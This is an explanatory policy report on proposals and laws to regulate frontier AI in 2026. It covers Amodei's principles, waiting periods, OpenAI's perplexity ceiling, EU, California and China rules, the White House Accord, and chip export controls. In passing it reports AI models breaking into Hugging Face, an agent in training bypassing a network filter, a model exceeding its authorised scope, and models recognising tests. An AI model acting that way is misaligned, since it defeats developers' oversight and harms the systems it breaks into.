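By November, Amodei was asking Congress to act, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. The fullest press account of how these principles would work is UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

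| Principle | What companies would have to do | Who would check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and report serious incidents publicly | Independent auditors |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Government agencies or outside testers they license, with power to block a release |
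| Embedded evaluators | Give independent experts employee-like access | The evaluators, from inside the company |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Keep a much stronger new model out of work on its successors for 60 to 90 days | A government agency, which could extend the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Refrain from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards | A regulatory agency, which would set the levels |

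The first principle covers internal training and use, where all the break-ins of 2026 happened. Amodei wants all five principles in law because a single company that abandons its voluntary promises could put the public at risk, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. States could go further than the federal rules in most areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

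Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but thinks it is too weak. He doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that companies could not game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. He sees the same weakness in testing. The big laboratories already test their models, and he wants to know what happens when a model does badly.

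The proposal partly answers him, since it would let a regulator block a model. But it doesn't settle what the regulator should do with an inconclusive result like Astra's. Such a result would stop the release if the company had to prove safety, but the model would go on sale if the regulator had to prove danger. A law that left the burden of proof open might change very little.

Under the fifth principle, a law could cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or it could block models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards. Amodei prefers the threshold. One advantage is that a company can get past it by doing the safety work, whereas a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike. But the threshold could also turn a slowdown into a pause. If the necessary safeguards took five years to invent, nobody could legally train a stronger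 model during that time.

That is in tension with Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, but his objections based on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely would still apply.

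### How the waiting period works

Amodei's fourth principle, the most original of the five, would add a delay to the loop of recursive self-improvement. He compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

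Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days. This fits Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, which put the interval at three to four months in early 2026.

| Wait | Days per cycle on which the newest model can help | Share of the cycle | Most turns of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100% | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 106 | 88% | 26 |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% | 6 |
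| 90 days | 30 | 25% | 4 |

The last column divides 365 by the wait in days, which gives the maximum number of times a year that a model could help build a successor that then helps build another, even if building took no time. At today's pace this happens only about three times a year, so Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI shortened the cycle to 45 days, a 90-day wait would be much stricter, because two newer models would already exist by the time a model became available for research. The wait therefore limits the runaway acceleration that worries Amodei most much more than it limits ordinary progress.

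The example makes the wait look more severe than it is, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the newest model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the previous one makes them 1.7 times as fast. With a 90-day wait in a 120-day cycle, their average speed is (90 × 1.7 + 30 × 2) ÷ 120, or about 1.78. They go without the newest model for three-quarters of the cycle, but research slows by only 11%. With a 14-day wait, it slows by less than 2%. These speeds are invented, but the effect would be large only if each model were far more useful to researchers than the last.

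Counting days also treats every day of the cycle as equally valuable. If a new model is most useful in the weeks when researchers design its successor, as it might be, the wait would slow development more than the average implies. But companies work on several models at once, so help that comes too late for one could go to the next.

The waiting period would also have loopholes. OpenAI has said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, helped it improve the training and deployment of later versions. A waiting period that starts when training ends would not cover this. Amodei's law would cover only a "significantly" stronger model, so a company could avoid the wait by releasing several improvements that were each too small to qualify. The law could deal with this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

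The exemption for safety work will be harder to police. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and makes a better product. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check what a new model is working on, but they would need to see research plans and computer logs, the kind of material companies most want to keep private.

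### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose an evolving limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds, and the limit could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, though it more clearly places the burden of proof on the developer. But Altman and Brockman also want a limit for perfectly aligned models, because people might lose control of even a well-meaning system that was far beyond their understanding.

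The first test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. For the height of the ceiling, OpenAI would use perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester notes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

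log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the mathematical model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%. A ceiling would have to make fine distinctions, since a few percentage points separate models with very different abilities.

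Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in September on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Using perplexity is a serious attempt to measure it. Perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training, which a count of training compute misses.

Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which rivals presumably can't use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Testers could correct for that by averaging over characters, but they would still need a common text that no laboratory had trained on. Pachocki hopes that companies will find a way to compare scores if they commit to openness. He has not named a first limit or a date, according to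 PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let through nearly everything OpenAI built in between, including its reasoning models. The "other evaluations" that OpenAI insists on are therefore essential, but models increasingly recognise them as tests.

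OpenAI also doesn't explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If the companies agreed on the ceiling among themselves, they would face the antitrust problem again.

### What the companies did

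Both companies had slowed down in some ways by then. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says the company also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

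The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By late November OpenAI was publishing perplexity scores for GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model, so the interruption had not delayed it for long.

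Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security work, more than 100 others are following them, and staff fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei concedes will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

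Only some of these measures count as pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes restrictions on a company's inputs or methods, which slow the growth of capabilities, from delays in releasing a finished model, which don't. Anthropic's pretraining delay and 14-day rule count as pacing, as do OpenAI's training pauses. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and holding back Anthropic's newer models protect the public from those models, but the companies can still use them to build better ones.

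Six weeks is about a third of a 120-day cycle, which is a real sacrifice if it happened as described. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. But Anthropic had mentioned the delay in October in its prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts on that basis that something in the schedule moved. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better proof, which embedded evaluators could provide by inspecting training schedules and confirming the dates.

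Not every other company slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). When one company delays by a few weeks, its staff get time to work on safety, but the field as a whole gains little.

### Self-interest and the votes for a law

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not mind the delay, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Gains like this encourage the suspicion that calls for restraint are good for business. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf thinks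 Amodei's concern is genuine, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and he will revise any that hinder it.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and internal risk assessments, so a law requiring them would mostly impose new costs on its rivals. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's essay a month later supported letting states go further. That may reflect a change of mind or a reaction to the leak.

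Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period for much stronger models falls first on whoever is ahead, and keeping full liability exposes a rich company to lawsuits. Rules limited to frontier models would also spare most start-ups, at least until one tried to build such a model. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds in Anthropic's defence that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas this argument is taking place in public, before people who are already wary of the industry. Publicity offers some protection while Congress debates the principles. It will offer less when an agency settles technical details, such as what counts as a "significantly" stronger model, because few people outside the laboratories will be able to follow the discussion.

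Congress is the more immediate obstacle. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, that would still require 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for making companies protect their model weights, and perhaps for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Those measures would fulfil part of Amodei's first principle, but they don't include the waiting period or the capability thresholds that would slow development.

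## The case for step-by-step rules

The European Union, California, New York and China all have rules that let companies keep developing frontier models but attach duties to the work. They passed these rules without first agreeing how fast AI should advance. Supporters of this approach think nobody knows enough yet to choose a speed for the whole field. Risks also differ by use. A chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose and an agent that breaks into a server need different safeguards, and a limit on training would not target either risk precisely. Under step-by-step rules, people keep the benefits of new models, and legislators can amend a rule that works badly. A government can also act without the consent of rival powers, as California did when it passed its law without China's.

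California's record is a fair example of such correction. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a frontier model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended starting with transparency, and in September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires a state department to advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new law.

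The case for step-by-step rules assumes that people will survive the mistakes they need to learn from, which supporters of a pause dispute. Also, a law that a country passes without a rival's consent doesn't bind that rival, except when the rival wants to sell products in that country.

### Resilience instead of limits on development

The best-known argument for ordinary regulation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but slowly, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Hospitals and courts need years to change how they work, even though a laboratory can improve a model in months. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will arrive "over decades". If that is right, societies have time to adapt, and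 governments do not need to control the technology at its source.

The two authors use "nonproliferation" for control at the source, meaning measures to keep powerful models in few hands. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it occurs. With fraudulent emails, for example, a model asked for a polite message about an overdue invoice cannot check whether the invoice exists, but a mail filter can check the sender and the link. Filtering is therefore the better defence, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

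Nonproliferation also relies on a single chokepoint, which a leak of the model's weights would remove altogether. To use invented numbers, one barrier that stops 95% of attacks lets 5% through, while four weaker defences that each stop 70% would together let through about 0.8% (0.3⁴) if they fail independently. But an AI model that is good at finding flaws in all kinds of software might get past several of them at once.

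Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a reading group's summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds the technical and policy skills that defence requires, and the third would help however AI develops. The fourth makes sense only if AI stays under human control, so the programme partly depends on the forecast that it will. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that the essay's reasoning does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs, so the essay is not an argument against regulation in general.

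*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by the same authors, still favors resilience but sounds less confident that governments will provide it. Narayanan's slides had said that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track". The later essay says governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and that if policymakers keep neglecting it, they may be forced into nonproliferation measures that cost more and work less well. In the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes's summary, extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden some who would not be responsible for them, and bypass normal government processes. The main objection the essay considers is that resilience needs many more people to act. A ban on a model binds a few companies, but every hospital would have to patch its own software.

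The incidents of 2026 support both sides. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with an open-weight model, which is the kind of widely available defence that resilience needs. But the attackers were OpenAI models still being tested, and they did damage before any industry had adopted them. The slow spread of AI through the economy gives no protection against an agent that escapes from its developer's own computers, which is a reason to want rules for developers as well.

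### The parts of a frontier AI law

A law of this kind starts with a threshold that determines whom it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute because a company knows that figure before training starts but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Training compute may become a less useful measure over time.

A company above the threshold then writes a safety framework, which lists the abilities the company considers dangerous, the tests for them and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. For example, the company might commit to keeping a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen on hardened servers, with filters on biological questions. If the law requires the company to publish and follow the framework, these voluntary commitments become enforceable, though the company still chooses much of what they contain. The company applies the framework to each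 model in a risk assessment before release and, under stricter rules, before its own staff use the model.

Incident reports identify problems the tests missed, and independent auditors check whether the company followed its written commitments. Fines and the power to withdraw a model give the company a reason to comply. Withdrawal is the stronger penalty, but it works only while the company still controls the model's weights.

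### One model in the EU, California and China

An American company with annual revenue of $20 billion might train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough compute to train a trillion-parameter model on about 33 trillion tokens. It is 20 times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk and twice California's threshold for a frontier model. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady rate, it passes the EU's threshold on day 5 and California's on day 50.

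The company's first duty in the EU could come before day 1. Article 52 of the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and a company that has booked the chips knows. For a model it means to sell in Europe, it must also:

- appoint a representative in the EU;
- write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model;
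- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data;
- test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft.

These duties are broad, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that spells them out. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company writes a safety framework, sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release, and normally brings in outside evaluators. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably about as safe as one already assessed,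 or if it cannot find anyone qualified. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and some other harms within fifteen. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with the Act, and must find other ways to show that they do where they haven't signed.

In California the company counts as a "large frontier developer" because its revenue exceeds $500 million. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases the model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to use any. The law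 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the AI Act does. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The law's incident reporting requirement is much narrower. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it unless it fell under the deception clause.

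New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 after late amendments. Its usual deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and it creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could use a certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. That would reward companies for accepting an audit, although bodies competing for their business might be tempted to set easy tests.

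China's rules address a different worry, which is what AI services say to the public. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep illegal content out of the output, and the measures define illegal content in political as well as criminal terms. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. A business that builds a public service on another company's foundation model is supposed to use one that the authorities have registered.

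Under rules in force since September 2025, the company would also have to label what the model produces, visibly for users and invisibly in the file's metadata. If it offered a companion with a personality, the rules on human-like services that took effect in July 2026 would also apply. The published draft of those rules required providers to make clear that users were talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours, and step in when a user seemed suicidal or severely dependent. China has no binding equivalent of SB 53's catastrophic-risk reports, though a government-backed safety framework discusses loss of control.

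| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the model under the rules | Release in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | A service for the public in mainland China |
| Main steps before or at release | Notice to the Commission, tests, risk reduction, documentation | Published framework and risk report | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content tests |
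| Outside check | Usually, under the code | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Review by the authorities |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report illegal content after stopping it |
| Main penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Correction orders and suspension of the service |
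| Power to remove the model from the market | Yes | No | Yes |

The penalties differ enormously. For the imagined company, 3% of turnover is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue. New York can charge up to $3 million for a repeat offence, or about 79 minutes' revenue. A small fine can still matter if it leads to bad publicity or a lawsuit, but a company that expects a month's lead over a rival will not stop to avoid a $1 million fine.

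### How far market access reaches

The EU can bind the imagined company because the company wants European customers, but the effects can reach well beyond Europe. Companies often adopt the EU's standard everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. The law scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect," and it is likely for some parts of the Act and unlikely for others. A company trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so better security for the weights and more thorough testing for biological risks protect Americans too. But it applies labels and political filters to the finished service, so it can limit them to places where the law requires them.

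The same mechanism applies to Chinese developers. A company such as DeepSeek that places a model above the threshold on the EU market has the same safety duties as OpenAI, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. Those duties would be harder to enforce if the company had no European office or revenue and had already published the weights.

China's rules have little hold on leading American developers because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing has no service to suspend. If Chinese users reach a foreign service anyway, the 2023 measures let regulators arrange to block it. The EU could gradually lose its leverage in the same way. In 2024 Meta kept some of its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The more a law costs a company relative to what it earns in a market, the more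 attractive it becomes to withhold products there.

These laws also mostly don't cover models that are never released. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and the Chinese measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public. The EU's code calls for signatories to assess models during development, but only those they intend to sell in Europe. A company could keep its strongest model for internal research, where it might do the most to speed up the development of its successors, and have very few obligations under EU rules, though it would still have to send California a quarterly summary. None of these laws requires a company to warn a foreign victim, either. If OpenAI had owed a report on the Medicare breach, it would have sent it to officials in California or Brussels, and Australia would have depended on them to pass it on.

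### The White House Accord

Washington has so far preferred to regulate frontier models with the companies' consent. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for access to advanced models for about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A voluntary framework followed in August. The government did not publish it, which made smaller laboratories unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

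The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is at least public. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
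2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

On paper, the accord goes further than the AI Act in one respect by covering training as well as release, and its language on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. But it leaves nearly every detail to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. It also does not cover the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

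Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it may also have a little legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, mentions the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for breaking its public promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which might include false claims about safety. It would have an easier case against a company that hired no auditor than against one whose controls were not "robust". Cato also likes that companies can choose their auditors without government licensing, which can be slow and rigid. The drawback is that these auditors might be too lenient. Karpf sees the same risk in embedded evaluators, who might turn out as lenient as Enron's accountants.

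AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that others were less impressed. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The government has since added some dates. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the signatories on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from Russia's state news agency Sputnik, quotes a further promise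 to announce by that date a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

These promises are easier to check than the original ones, since whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and the companies will coordinate the work through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to *EUA*, an account of the statement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The companies being audited will therefore have a large part in deciding what counts as passing. The 3 December commitments, as reported, also don't require anyone to publish an auditor's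 findings.

### Federal law and state law

The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The hard question for Congress is whether such a law should override state laws (preemption). It could set minimum duties and let states such as California or New York demand more (a floor), or it could forbid them to demand more (a ceiling).

Companies that want a federal ceiling on state rules say they cannot follow fifty different rulebooks, and that a single state should not set policy for a technology with national security uses. The complaint about fifty rulebooks is weaker for frontier safety laws, because New York largely copied California and a company can meet much of both laws with the same documents. It is stronger for the many state bills on other uses of AI, such as hiring and insurance. Supporters of state laws reply that Washington has offered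 little to replace them. They can also use the main argument for step-by-step regulation, that it helps to try several rules if nobody knows yet which ones work.

Attempts to impose a ceiling have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He could not repeal them himself, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. One likely argument is that a state may not regulate business beyond its borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California can make a similar argument about AI models that companies sell to Californians, though the argument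 would be weaker for models used only inside a laboratory in another state.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of a Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). So some people in both parties and in the industry were interested in a national law before the midterm elections changed who would write it.

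Democrats will control both houses from January. Parekh's *AI* newsletter (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee for it. A bill that only strikes down state laws now has very little chance, since a Republican Senate rejected one almost unanimously. Strong federal minimum standards could pass, but Trump would probably veto them. The remaining possibility is a trade in which Democrats get binding audits and incident reports and Trump gets limits on what states may add for frontier developers. Democrats have little reason to hurry, because New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets, and both it and California's will stay in force unless Congress or a court blocks them.

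## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Trump is reluctant to bind American developers partly because he fears that a hostile country might be the first to build AI strong enough to let it dominate other countries. Audits and incident reports do nothing to address that fear. People who share it can accept that today's models are unsafe and still argue that China would run the same risks, and that if Chinese developers did keep control of their models, democracies would have to live with whatever Beijing chose to do with those models.

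They disagree about what to do. Some want the United States to build AI as fast as it can. Amodei wants American companies to have a large enough lead that they can be cautious. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants governments to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to winning such a race, so that no one wins it.

### The administration's position

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, describe a race for "global dominance" and compare it to the space race. The White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

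Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June 2026, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that America's large defence budget would not protect it, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his answer to people who want a stop: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." His claim that China won't pause is a prediction, and nobody has tested it by offering Beijing a pause that both sides could check.

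The administration does not quite favour an unrestrained race. Bessent told a House committee in September that it wants "the optimal growth rate", with safeguards alongside innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But the safeguards it has accepted are mostly voluntary, so they can be dropped whenever they seem to threaten the US lead.

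Amodei shares much of Bessent's fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. This makes export controls part of his safety policy. If the controls held Chinese progress to 90% of its present speed, American companies could also slow by 10% without losing ground. People who want to extend the lead can therefore support the same chip ban as people who want to use the lead to slow down.

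### How the export controls work

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The chipmaking machines come from a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the fast memory beside each processor comes mainly from South Korea. Nearly every stage uses American technology. On that basis, the United States claims legal authority over some foreign-made products, so a sale from Taiwan to China can require US government permission.

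The Commerce Department began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. Its main measure is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the 2023 version of the rules, a chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. The department can still approve sales of chips that need a licence.

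Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print equally fine patterns, so they tend to produce fewer working chips. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. In the Action Plan, the White House admitted gaps in the controls on chipmaking and asked for new measures to close them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

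A Chinese developer can get around these rules in several ways, the simplest of which is to rent chips. An operator could legally install a large cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia and sell time on it to almost anyone. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* noted that the 2025 plan did not address this loophole, and the Commerce Department did not act on it until November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also applies when an operator starts using chips it already has to serve such a company, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It will be easy to evade if a customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere.

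Smuggling is the other route for hardware. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, then handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

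Chip controls do not cover distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way. The American model runs on its owner's computers and only text crosses the border, so customs officers have no chips to intercept.

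### The H200 and three new bills

The US government has also changed its policy on which chips can be sold to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China.

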